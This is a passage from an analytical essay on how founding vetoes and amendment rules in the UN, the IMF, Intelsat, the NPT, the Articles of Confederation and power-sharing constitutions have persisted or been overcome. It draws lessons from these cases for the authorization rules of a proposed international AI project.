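Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, and both names appear in the official text of the 1965 amendments (United Nations, 1966). But the People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since a General Assembly vote in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat after the Soviet Union broke up. Mao Zedong supported the plans for the UN in 1945, when the Chinese veto was going to his enemy Chiang Kai-shek. James points out that Mao's government inherited that veto twenty-six years later.

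A veto can therefore pass to a very different government without anyone changing the rule. In a joint AI project, the founders might issue each government a digital key for giving its approval. If two governments claimed to represent South Korea, somebody would have to decide which one held the key. An amendment rule would not settle that, and whoever decided would in effect be reassigning a veto.

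UN members also softened the veto by reinterpreting it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. In practice, the Council passes resolutions even when a permanent member abstains or is absent (Felsenthal and Machover 2014). This practice allowed the Council to pass its resolutions on the Korean War in the summer of 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting meetings because the People's Republic of China had not received the Chinese seat.

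Permanent members had reason to accept this reading because it let them tolerate a decision without endorsing it. The same reading would be harder to reach with a model trained to wait for nine approvals, because the model would treat an absent government as if it had refused. The founders would have to decide in advance whether silence counts as consent, whereas the UN could settle that through practice.

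### Why the UN reform talks are still stuck

Governments have been negotiating over Security Council reform since 2009 without agreeing on a package. The grievance is that more than 140 of today's UN members were not among the founders, and that Africa has 1.6 billion people but no permanent seat. The president of Ethiopia made the point about Africa to the General Assembly in September 2026, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026).

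Critics of the present Council want different things, however. The African Group (2026) asks for at least two permanent seats. It would prefer to abolish the veto, but wants new permanent members to have it for as long as it exists. India also considers a permanent seat without a veto second-class, according to *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Pakistan opposes any new permanent seats and would rather add elected ones. It suggests that a permanent member that used its veto would be more isolated in a Council of 26 where resolutions needed at least 16 votes. Russia supports seats for African and Asian countries but not for additional Western ones, according to *Масса вето* (Севрюк and Костина, 2026).

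Because the critics are so divided, the permanent members have seldom had to defend their vetoes alone. India complained in October 2026 that a "disguised, de facto veto" was holding up the talks themselves, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). Barberà and Jackson's models predict such an outcome, because an unpopular rule survives when its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. The African and Indian positions also suggest that Brazil, if it joined an AI project, might ask for a tenth veto instead of an end to the other nine. A tenth veto would be fairer to Brazil but would make the next change even harder.

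Some governments and campaigners now want to use Article 109. Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in 2024, a coalition of civil society groups began campaigning for one in 2025, and Japan's prime minister told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter should be reviewed. A conference now needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members. In CIVICUS's *GLOBAL GOVERNANCE* (2026), Heba Aly, the coalition's director, says this is well within reach.

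One objection to a conference is that all five permanent members would have to ratify its results. Ryan accepts this, but replies that every amendment needs their ratification, and that a conference could still put the five under public pressure or adopt declarations that need no ratification. The Assembly already applies some pressure of this kind. Since 2022, it has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Assembly examined a veto by China and Russia over a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. Such debates may make a government hesitate to use its veto, but they do not overturn it.

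Other governments worry that a conference would reopen the UN's commitments on human rights and gender equality. They fear a form of capture, which the ratification rule does guard against. But Aly says that recent attempts in the Assembly to weaken such norms have failed to win two-thirds of the vote. If she is right, the two-thirds requirement would probably be enough protection without five individual vetoes.

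### How the United States kept its veto at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay what they owe abroad. It allocates votes mostly by quota, the amount each member contributes, so a founder's share can shrink as other economies grow. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, the United States received about 31 per cent of the quotas. An amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement needed approval from three-fifths of the members, holding four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment alone.

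By the 1970s, Europe and Japan had recovered from the war, oil exporters had grown rich and many new countries had joined the International Monetary Fund. The American share of the votes was about to fall to just under 20 per cent, too little to block an amendment. The United States kept its veto because an amendment that took effect in 1978 raised the required share of the votes from 80 to 85 per cent, which allowed any member with more than 15 per cent to block.

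The other members got something in return. The same amendment legalised floating exchange rates, which suited the many countries that had already abandoned fixed ones, and it accompanied a reallocation of quotas that favoured oil exporters. The higher threshold also helped western European countries, which could block decisions if they voted together. The United States could still stop the whole package under the old rule, so it was well placed to ask for a new threshold in exchange for its support.

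The United States now has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, only one and a half points more than it needs for a veto. China has about 6 per cent. In 2010, members agreed to move about 6 per cent of quotas towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The latest completed quota review, in December 2023, raised every member's quota by half, so the shares did not change. The IMF's governors asked for ideas by June 2025 on how to realign the shares, but members had not agreed on a new formula by then.

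While the 2010 IMF reform was waiting for approval from the US Congress, China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. The bank's most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, and China took about 26 per cent, so it gave itself a veto that it lacked the power to exercise at the IMF. China's motives were probably mixed, since the bank finances infrastructure, which is not the IMF's job.

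A founder can keep its veto even under a formula that adjusts votes to economic weight. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States' share of the equity could fall from 52 per cent to 34 per cent, and it could still block any amendment. If it expected its share to fall further, it could ask for a three-quarters threshold in exchange for approving some other change that everyone wanted. To prevent this, the members would have to fix both the threshold and the formula in place.

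### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Governments set up Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's draft, in 1964 to run a worldwide communications satellite system. The American company Comsat managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the shares. Later members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and existing shares shrank in proportion to make room for them, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 per cent. On important questions, Comsat also needed the support of others holding at least 12.5 per cent.

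The 1964 agreement was explicitly interim and called for definitive arrangements to replace it. Its drafters hoped these would begin by 1970, but the interim agreement stayed in force until the new arrangements were ready. The definitive agreements needed the support of members with two-thirds of the shares. The United States could therefore have kept its majority by refusing to agree to any replacement.

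The United States agreed to a new system anyway. Governments finished the definitive agreements in 1971, and these took effect in 1973. Each member's investment share now depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, whatever its share. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, regardless of their shares. An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s.

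The United States probably accepted this for several reasons. It wanted one global system, which required foreign cooperation because a satellite call between New York and Paris needs a ground station in France. Foreign telephone authorities could have used undersea cables instead, or built their own satellites, as some European governments wanted to do. A smaller share also meant a smaller bill, and American companies still made most of the equipment. Finally, it would have been awkward for the United States to insist that the arrangement was permanent after signing an agreement that everyone called interim.

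The most important of these reasons may not apply to AI. A satellite network is worth little to a country if no other country will connect to it, whereas a country could use a powerful AI system entirely at home. The United States would have a comparable reason to compromise only while it depended on its partners for something else, such as Dutch lithography machines. Intelsat does show that a founder may give up a blocking position peacefully, and that a rule tying each member's votes to its use of the system can then keep redistributing power without new negotiations.

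### A privileged class with a closing date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, allows nuclear weapons only for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. About thirty other states therefore also hold a veto, but only while they serve on the board.

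India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea did so later, but the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, so its definition of a nuclear-weapon state still excludes all three. In 2008, a group of countries that export nuclear materials exempted India from rules that had barred most of this trade with it. This gave India one of the main benefits of recognition while it remained outside the treaty. States that wanted to abolish the nuclear-weapon states' privilege negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

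There was a good reason for the fixed date, even though it looks arbitrary. If any country could become a recognised nuclear power by testing a weapon, the treaty would reward the proliferation it was meant to prevent. An AI agreement that gave approval rights to every state with a frontier model would similarly encourage states to build one. This is probably the best argument for a closed list of founders, but it justifies only refusing vetoes to states that break the rules, not keeping the original nine permanently.

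The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had one chance to renegotiate. After the treaty's first twenty-five years, a majority could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995, they extended it indefinitely in return for promises about disarmament. States without nuclear weapons could then no longer make later extensions depend on whether the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had kept those promises.

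### When the American states stopped waiting for unanimity

Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, amendments needed approval from Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. Congress had war debts to pay but could not levy taxes. When it asked for the power to tax imports, Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 was enough to defeat the proposal. New York blocked a revised version in 1786.

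The Philadelphia convention of 1787 was supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation. Instead, it wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. The new government began work in 1789 with eleven states. North Carolina joined later that year, and Rhode Island joined in 1790, after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

This was a revolution in Abramowitz and colleagues' sense, since the change passed under the new rule but not under the old one. It worked partly because the nine did not claim to bind the others. Some founding privileges survived, however. To win over the smaller states, the convention gave every state two senators, and the new constitution forbids depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Rhode Island can therefore still block an amendment that would take away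 its equal vote, although it lost its veto over amendments in general.

### Getting round a blocked rule

In most of these cases, governments got around a blocked amendment by reinterpreting the rule, granting exceptions to it or using another institution. In 1950, the UN General Assembly decided that it could recommend military and economic action itself when a veto stopped the Security Council from acting. Its recommendations are not binding, so the Assembly could bypass the Council but not replace it. The American states and the governments that replaced the League of Nations could do more because they had the means to run a new organisation.

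Members of an AI project might not have those means. The states that ratified the American constitution took their land, taxes and militias with them, whereas newcomers would leave MacAskill's project without models or computing power. The United States, which has half of the computing power on its territory, could leave much more easily. The same rule might therefore lock in the weaker members, while the strongest could escape it.

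A surviving veto is also hard to interpret if its holder is powerful anyway. The United States would have great influence over the UN even without a veto, so its case is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Britain and France are better evidence. Both lost their empires and fell well behind the strongest powers, but kept the same veto. Neither had a share of votes that could shrink, as the United States had at the IMF, and nobody could remove them without their consent. A named list of nine founders would protect those states in the same way.

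These cases cannot show how often founding vetoes survive. There are only five, and people remember them because they lasted unusually long or broke down dramatically. They are also not independent, since the United States or the states that formed it helped found all of them. A fair estimate would also need to include forgotten organisations whose founders quietly gave up their privileges, and organisations that were never founded because somebody insisted on a veto.

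## Power-sharing constitutions overtaken by population change

Some countries have given vetoes to named communities, much as the UN gave them to named states, and the communities have then grown at different rates. Under power-sharing, the main groups in a divided country share its offices so that none has to fear domination by the others. Juon and Bochsler, in *The two faces of power-sharing*, identify three constitutional elements: seats in parliament for every group, places in the government, and a right to veto decisions. Small communities want these guarantees because they expect to be outvoted, which is also why small founders of an AI project would want a veto.

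### Lebanon's ratio of six to five

Lebanon held its only official census in 1932, under French rule. Christians made up about 53 per cent of the population, according to Fanack's *Population of Lebanon*. In 1943, as the country became independent, a Maronite Christian leader and a Sunni Muslim leader made an unwritten agreement called the National Pact. They reserved the presidency for Maronites, the post of prime minister for Sunnis and that of speaker of parliament for Shia Muslims. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, or 54.5 per cent of the seats, close to their share of the population in the census.

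Muslims later became the majority. According to Country Studies, an American reference series, governments deliberately avoided a new census, and Christian communities, especially the Maronites, feared they would lose their privileges if one were held. Anyone who wanted a different ratio therefore had no official figure to cite.

The ratio was legally easy to change. Bogaards (2019), in *Formal and Informal Consociational Institutions*, points out that the constitution left the allocation of seats to the electoral law, which parliament changed for every election. But the ratio also gave Christians a majority in parliament, with 54 of the 99 seats before the civil war, so the 45 Muslim deputies needed at least five Christian votes to pass a new law. The reservation of the three top offices did not appear in any law, so it had no amendment procedure. Bogaards suggests that its being unwritten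 may be why it has proved so hard to change.

The ratio lasted until the end of the civil war of 1975 to 1990. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) counts it among the issues associated with the war. Others included the presence of armed Palestinian groups. The Taif Agreement of 1989 moved some of the president's powers to the cabinet and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament. This reduced the Christians' share of seats by 4.5 percentage points, but they still had more seats than their share of the population would have given them.

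The settlement also created a formal veto. If the cabinet cannot agree on a basic issue, two-thirds of the ministers must approve a decision, so a group with just over a third can block it. In 2008, fighters from the Shia movement Hezbollah occupied parts of Beirut, and the agreement that ended the crisis gave the opposition 11 of the 30 ministers, enough for a veto. Bogaards concludes that writing the veto down only reinforced the older practice of backing demands with the threat of violence.

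Lebanon's leaders have called the system temporary from the beginning. The 1926 constitution used that word for the sharing of public posts, the National Pact was an interim measure, according to Country Studies' *The National Pact*, and the Taif Agreement called for the system's gradual abolition. None of the three set a date for the guarantees to lapse, and a Maronite still has to be president.

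### Cyprus's unamendable articles

Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 per cent of the population when Cyprus became independent in 1960. The constitution gave them 30 per cent of the seats in parliament, three of the ten ministers, 30 per cent of civil service posts and 40 per cent of the army. They also elected the vice-president, who, like the Greek Cypriot president, could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish deputies.

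Cyprus's 1960 constitution has 48 "basic" articles that nobody may amend, according to the legal database Legislationline. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed these articles by treaty. Changing any other article required the votes of two-thirds of the Greek Cypriot deputies and two-thirds of the Turkish Cypriot deputies.

Each side soon used its powers in one dispute to apply pressure in another. In 1961, Turkish Cypriot deputies blocked tax legislation, partly because the government had been slow to fill their civil service quota. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have abolished the vetoes and separate majorities and reduced the quotas to match the population. Several would have changed basic articles, so they could not have been lawfully adopted even if both communities had agreed. Turkey rejected the proposals, and fighting began in December.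 Turkish Cypriots then stopped taking part in the government, though the two sides still dispute whether they walked out or were driven out. In 1974, Turkey invaded after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and the island remains divided.

Population change had little to do with the breakdown of Cyprus's power-sharing constitution, which lasted little more than three years. Turkish Cypriots were over-represented from the start, as the nine founding states of an AI project would be. Many Greek Cypriots had never accepted the constitution, and they had no peaceful way to revise it because it could not be amended.

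The constitution stayed in force after the partnership between Greek and Turkish Cypriots ended. Greek Cypriot deputies continued to amend the non-basic articles without Turkish Cypriot votes. The preamble to one such law, also on Legislationline, justifies this by the "law of necessity", since Turkish Cypriots do not take part in the House. In 1985, the House enlarged itself to 80 seats and reserved 24 of them, or 30 per cent, for Turkish Cypriots, but those seats are empty. The remaining members therefore formally kept the Turkish Cypriot share of seats while governing as if the Turkish Cypriot veto did not exist.

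### Bosnia's three peoples

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina is an annex to the Dayton Agreement, which ended the war of 1992 to 1995. It reserves one seat each for Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs in the three-member presidency, and five each in the fifteen-member upper chamber, the House of Peoples. If most of a group's delegates declare that a proposal would harm their people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority of each group's delegates to pass. In the 2013 census, about 50 per cent of the population were Bosniacs, 31 per cent Serbs and 15 per cent Croats. Citizens who do not declare themselves Bosniac, Croat or Serb cannot stand for these offices.

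According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), international mediators reluctantly accepted the reserved offices because some of the warring parties insisted on them. Knowing that the arrangement probably conflicted with human rights, the mediators added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, so that the offices might later be phased out.

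Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion. In 2009 the Court ruled in their favour, by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 on the presidency. The judges accepted that the exclusion was meant to restore peace while the ceasefire was very fragile. But they noted that the former enemies had since given up control of their separate armies, and that other forms of power-sharing would not shut everyone else out. They did not require Bosnia to adopt simple majority rule.

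Bosnia has still not complied, almost seventeen years later. Officials told the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina that the country had implemented 83 per cent of the Court's judgments against it, about 170 decisions, but not a group of five on discrimination in elections. The Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1545th meeting (HR) from 2 to 4 December 2025* (2025) listed *Sejdić and Finci* as still under supervision.

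Amending Bosnia's constitution requires two-thirds of those voting in the lower house and the agreement of the House of Peoples, where Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs each hold a veto. Parliament passed an amendment in March 2009, but it did not change the offices reserved for each group. Those offices are harder to change because each group wants something different. Croat parties want to change how the Croat member of the presidency is elected, because Bosniacs vote in the same contest and are numerous enough to decide the result.

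A Bosnian working group on the constitution and the election law was due to finish by February 2026. In October it was still concluding its work and had two rival proposals, according to Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao*. On 4 December, Croatian prime minister Andrej Plenković urged Bosnia to amend the election law at the start of the new government's term, Sarajevo Times' *Plenkovic* (2026) reported. The same day, Bosnian foreign minister Elmedin Konaković wanted the constitution amended first, according to Oslobođenje's *Konaković ponovio kakav je dogovor Trojka postigla sa HDZ-om prije četiri godine* (2026).

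### South Africa's five-year guarantee

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 guaranteed parties a share of government based on the seats they won, without naming any group. A party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to cabinet posts, and one with at least 80 could appoint a deputy president, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Executive Branch Reform*. The National Party, which had ruled under apartheid, won 82 seats in the election of April 1994. Its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became second deputy president under Nelson Mandela.

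The guarantee had to end by 1999. Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), argued fiercely over whether to accept even that. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, Joe Slovo thought democracy was worth a compromise of at most five years, while Pallo Jordan objected that the constitution should not force a coalition on a party that had won an election.

In return for accepting an end date, the National Party received other protections as well as a few years in office. Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform* describes how the negotiators agreed, before the election, on principles that an elected body had to follow when it wrote the final constitution. The principles protected individual rights and independent courts for everyone. Civil servants, many of them white, also received assurances about their jobs and pensions, and people who had committed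 political crimes could seek amnesty. The Constitutional Court rejected the first version of the final constitution in September 1996 because parts of it broke the agreed principles, and approved a revised version in December.

The final constitution did not guarantee parties a share of government. According to Dixon (1996), in *De Klerk bails out as constitution passes*, the National Party had hoped to keep such a guarantee. It announced its departure the day after the Constitutional Assembly adopted the text in May 1996. The ANC's *South African Government of National Unity (GNU)* reports that De Klerk also complained that his party had too little influence in the government. The party left on 30 June, almost three years before the deadline. The Inkatha Freedom Party stayed, the government continued and no civil war followed.

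The National Party won 20 per cent of the vote in 1994, 7 per cent in 1999 and less than 2 per cent in 2004, after which it disbanded. If the constitution had named the party and permanently guaranteed it a deputy president, it would have kept that post even as almost all its voters left. Its former supporters still had their votes, their property and access to the courts, because the final constitution protected these for every citizen.

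### Whether naming the groups makes change harder

Juon and Bochsler distinguish "corporate" power-sharing rules, which name the groups, from "liberal" rules, which apply to whoever wins enough support. They scored the constitutions of 138 ethnically diverse countries from 1945 to 2016 for each type, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Constitution | Rules that name groups | Rules open to any group |
|---|---|---|
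| Bosnia, 1995–2016 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Cyprus, 1960–2016 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Lebanon, 1945–2016 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.14–0.16 |
| South Africa, 1993–1995 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.74–0.75 |

*Scores from Juon and Bochsler.*

They then compared each country with itself over time. Moving from 0 to 1 on the open scale was associated with a rise of 0.99 in their measure of free elections, which also runs from 0 to 1. The same move on the named-group scale was associated with a fall of 0.34. Few countries move that far. The second result is also fragile. It almost disappears with another common measure of democracy and turns positive in one of their checks. The gap between the two kinds of rule remained in all their tests.

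These results concern elections, so they bear only indirectly on how easily people can change the rules. The study's list of 25 periods of strong power-sharing gives a rough indication of how long the rules last. In 15 of them, the rules mainly named groups, and 8 of those were still in force when the data ended in 2016, compared with 3 of the 10 that relied mainly on open rules. This is weak evidence that named guarantees last longer. The numbers are small, South Africa's arrangement was meant to end, and the list counts Cyprus as still in force because the scores follow the constitutional text.

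A more convincing reason to expect named lists to be harder to adapt is that the groups already on them can block changes. In Bosnia, adding or removing a group means amending the constitution, and the present holders can refuse. In South Africa, a party could claim cabinet posts by winning 20 seats and lost that claim if it fell below 20, with no amendment needed. Stojanovic (2018) examined six systems that name their groups, including those of Belgium, Burundi and Northern Ireland, and found that all six had citizens who belonged to none of the main groups and were typically marginalised.

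There is less evidence on end dates. Some scholars hope that power-sharing will build enough trust to become unnecessary, and Bogaards accepts that this happened in Austria and the Netherlands, where old divisions lost their importance. But he knows of no country where the communities' leaders deliberately dismantled an established power-sharing system. South Africa's leaders avoided this problem by setting the end date at the beginning, before anyone had grown used to the guarantee.

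One argument for temporary guarantees is that groups need them most just after a war. Juon and Bochsler found no sign that power-sharing did more for democracy in those years than at other times, and the open kind seemed to do slightly less. They did not test whether power-sharing did more to prevent renewed fighting in those years, which is the main reason for adopting it.

### The defence that the guarantees kept the peace

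Judge Ljiljana Mijović, in a separate opinion on the Bosnian case reproduced by Lexploria, wrote that dividing the offices among the three peoples had made peace possible. She thought it very difficult to deny the legitimacy of rules needed to prevent further deaths. The wider record gives her some support, since McCulloch (2020), in *Consociational Power-Sharing Performance*, finds that power-sharing has done well at ending large-scale violence and including minorities, but less well at making decisions efficiently. Bosnia has not returned to war in thirty-one years, although the international office that oversees the peace agreement still describes the country's security as stable but fragile (OHR, *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement*, 2026).

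Lebanon and Cyprus both went to war while their guarantees were in force. That doesn't prove that the guarantees caused the wars, because countries adopt such rules when they are already in danger. The rules could also look more effective than they are, because groups that can agree to share power may be less hostile to begin with. Horowitz (2014) counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010 and found that only about 20 had reached a lasting agreement or practice of sharing power.

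Juon and Bochsler tried to address this by studying power-sharing that countries adopted under outside influence, for example because a mediator's own country already used it. Their main finding held, but they acknowledge that these influences only weakly predicted power-sharing rules. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart are sceptical of what large statistical studies can contribute here.

Outsiders may also deserve some credit for the peace. Foreign troops have been in Bosnia since 1995, and the High Representative has imposed laws when politicians could not agree. McCulloch writes in *Bumps in the road ahead* that outside powers can rescue a power-sharing government in a crisis but make local leaders less likely to learn to manage alone.

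Even if the guarantees ended a war, they might not need to be permanent. A defender of permanent guarantees could answer that a community which knows its veto will expire may fight before then, as a declining state might in Powell's model. South Africa's National Party had the army behind it in 1993 but did not fight. It could expect the courts and the constitution to keep protecting its supporters, which neither community in Cyprus could have relied on.

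### How far this applies to states and an AI project

Lebanon is the closest parallel to the running case. The group with the larger share could block a change to that share, and it also benefited from the lack of a census. Founders of an AI project could benefit in the same way if votes depended on computing capacity or population. They might refuse inspections of their data centres or dispute the counting method, which would keep an old formula in place without a vote against a new one. A joint project would need to have the measuring done by a body that the founders could not stop.

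The defence based on peace applies less well to member states. Communities in one country live under the same police, courts and army, and people in a minority that loses a vote may lose their homes or their lives. New Zealand would not face that danger if the other members outvoted it on admitting Brazil, but it might if they could turn the AI against it. The experience of divided countries therefore gives some support to a veto over uses that threaten a member's survival, and much less to a veto over admission or over every amendment.

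A government can also decline to join an AI project or withdraw from it, whereas Bosnian citizens who belong to none of the three peoples cannot easily leave the state that excludes them. Excluding later members is therefore less severe, provided they can manage without the project's AI. A rule that names states is easier to apply than one that names ethnic groups, though a named state can still split or change its government.

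When Turkish Cypriots, who held vetoes under the constitution of Cyprus, stopped taking part in government, judges and deputies could invoke necessity and carry on without them. A model trained to follow the authorization rule could not make such an exception. If two estranged founders stopped responding, the other seven would have to retrain it or do without the actions that needed approval. Retraining would let the project resume, but it would also show that seven founders could remove the other two's veto whenever they called the situation an emergency.

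South Africa's bargain is the most useful precedent, although it is a single case and depended on unusual leaders. The National Party gave up a guaranteed place in power in return for permanent protections that applied to everyone. The Dutch could similarly accept an end date for their veto in return for a permanent ban on using the AI against any member. They would have to negotiate this while their lithography machines still gave them leverage, as the National Party did while it still controlled the army. They would also need a court like South Africa's Constitutional Court that could still reject a new model for breaking the ban once their veto had expired.

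## What cross-country studies show about rigidity and capture

Lebanon, Cyprus and Bosnia are well known partly because their arrangements went badly, so they cannot show what usually happens to a rule that is hard to change. To find out, researchers have compared hundreds of national constitutions, measuring how often countries amend them, how long they last and how often leaders rewrite them to stay in power. The results are better evidence of how governments would treat an amendment rule than of how long a rule trained into an AI model would last. A national constitution also has voters and courts to uphold it, which a joint AI project might lack.

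### Whether amendment rules slow change

The most sceptical study is *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015), which covered 790 past and present constitutions. None of the features it tested, such as the size of the required majority and the number of bodies that had to approve a change, significantly predicted how often a country amended its constitution. If anything, countries that required larger majorities amended slightly more often. A better predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Ginsburg and Melton attribute this to "amendment culture", meaning people's shared attitudes to amendment in general.

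Some comparisons fit this view. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules, but India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often. The United States has never changed the majorities it requires, yet it adopted four amendments between 1913 and 1920, and some members of Congress thought amendment had become too easy. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Albert (2022) considers the same constitution now unamendable in practice and blames partisan division, the growing number of states and Americans' reverence for the text, among other things.

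Tsebelis (2021) studies 94 democracies in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that, in theory, how hard a constitution is to amend depends on how many actors must agree and how far apart their preferences are. Because nobody can know those preferences in advance, his index uses only the rules. It adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve, and counts a referendum as 0.5. Greece needs three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, so it scores 1.10. If two chambers must agree, he counts them as one but raises the score according to how much their party make-up differs. The scores range from 0.5 to 1.51.

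Countries that score higher on the index amend less often. A score one standard deviation higher goes with an amendment frequency a third of a standard deviation lower. The rules matter, but they account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment frequency between countries.

Tsebelis's later chapter, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, expanded the sample to 103 democracies and used ratings from country experts to separate important amendments from trivial ones.

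| Amendments counted | Years with an amendment, per century | The same, if a referendum is also required |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 10 |
| Significant and fundamental | 12 | 4 |
| Fundamental only | 4 | 1 |

*Calculated from the regressions in Tsebelis's later chapter, for index scores of 0.9 (about average) and 1.4.*

Rigid constitutions tend to be amended rarely, while flexible ones range from frequently amended to almost never amended. Tsebelis concludes that a strict rule is enough to make amendments rare, but a lax rule only makes them possible. The result for fundamental amendments is less certain than the table suggests. Among the 72 countries that score at least 8 out of 10 for democracy, rigidity no longer has a statistically clear effect on the average rate of fundamental amendments (p = 0.21).

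### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure rigidity. Constitution writers can make amendment harder by requiring a large majority or the agreement of several bodies, and they tend to use one in place of the other. Tsebelis found that 89 per cent of countries with a single approving body require at least two-thirds of its votes, compared with 52 per cent of countries with three. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of one chamber, while Australia requires only simple majorities, but in three bodies. An index based on the size of the majority would therefore rate Australia as flexible, and one based on the number of bodies would rate Bulgaria as flexible.

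The existing rigidity indexes therefore agree poorly. Tsebelis's index has a correlation of 0.78 with one earlier index, though across only 17 countries, and 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's. Two studies of "rigidity" can thus rank countries in almost unrelated orders.

The samples differ too. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where the amendment rule may have little effect because rulers can ignore the constitution. They also gave a minor correction the same weight as a new system of government. Politicians have less reason to fight over minor corrections, so including many such corrections could hide the rules' effect on important changes.

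Democracies often keep their amendment rule when they replace their constitution, which complicates the measure of culture. If a country amends rarely under both constitutions, the cause may be the rule rather than an attitude. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that context matters but doubt that anyone can measure culture by counting amendments. In Greece, for example, the election between the two parliamentary votes on an amendment should let the public judge the proposal, but voters usually choose a party for other reasons. A waiting period for amending an AI project's rules might similarly cause delay without much deliberation.

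Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoid the circularity by using surveys of national values, for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended more often, and those less comfortable with uncertainty amended less often. This suggests that attitudes matter, though a survey about individualism is only indirect evidence of how a parliament would vote on an amendment.

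The two sides are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A strict rule probably limits how often a country can amend its constitution, while attitudes and party politics determine how close it comes to that limit. The founders of a new AI project would have no earlier agreement from which to judge its members' habits, so they could not count on a culture of compromise to make amendments easier under a strict rule.

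Their rule could also be far stricter than any rule in these studies. If each founder's consent counts as one body deciding by simple majority, the nine-founder rule scores 4.5 on Tsebelis's index, three times the score of the most rigid democracy. Forethought's fuller proposal, which requires two-thirds of the vote and two-thirds of the founders, would score about 1.33, within the range he studied. The American states required unanimity to amend the Articles of Confederation and never managed to amend them.

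### How long constitutions last

A rule can also end when a country replaces its whole constitution. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years.

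Elkins and colleagues explain this mainly by the ambitions of presidents and prime ministers. A leader who finds a limit inconvenient can obey it, amend it, get a court to reinterpret it, or discard the constitution. If amendment is easy, the leader is less likely to discard the constitution. In Brazil in 1937, for example, the constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, and they oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term.

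The statistics mostly support the idea that flexibility helps constitutions last. Elkins and colleagues found in 2009, in results Tsebelis quotes, that the risk of replacement fell as amendment became easier, but rose again when it was very easy. That would favour moderate flexibility, though nobody has established how much is best. Tsebelis is sceptical because the turning point lies in the middle of their range and because they mixed democracies with dictatorships. Of the nine democratic constitutions he lists as more than a century old, six are flexible, including those of Norway and the Netherlands, and three are rigid, including that of the United States.

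How long a constitution lasts is also a doubtful measure of its success. On this theory, an easily amended constitution survives partly because ambitious leaders can get what they want by amending it rather than replacing it. If Vargas had been able to remove his term limit by a simple vote, Brazil's constitution might have lasted longer but restrained him less. An authorization rule could likewise last fifty years because a dominant bloc kept amending it to suit itself.

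The nineteen-year midpoint does not apply to AI either. A country that replaces its constitution keeps its territory, tax offices and army, but weaker members that left an AI project would lose its models and computing power, so a rigid rule might bind them for longer.

### Presidents who try to outlast their term limits

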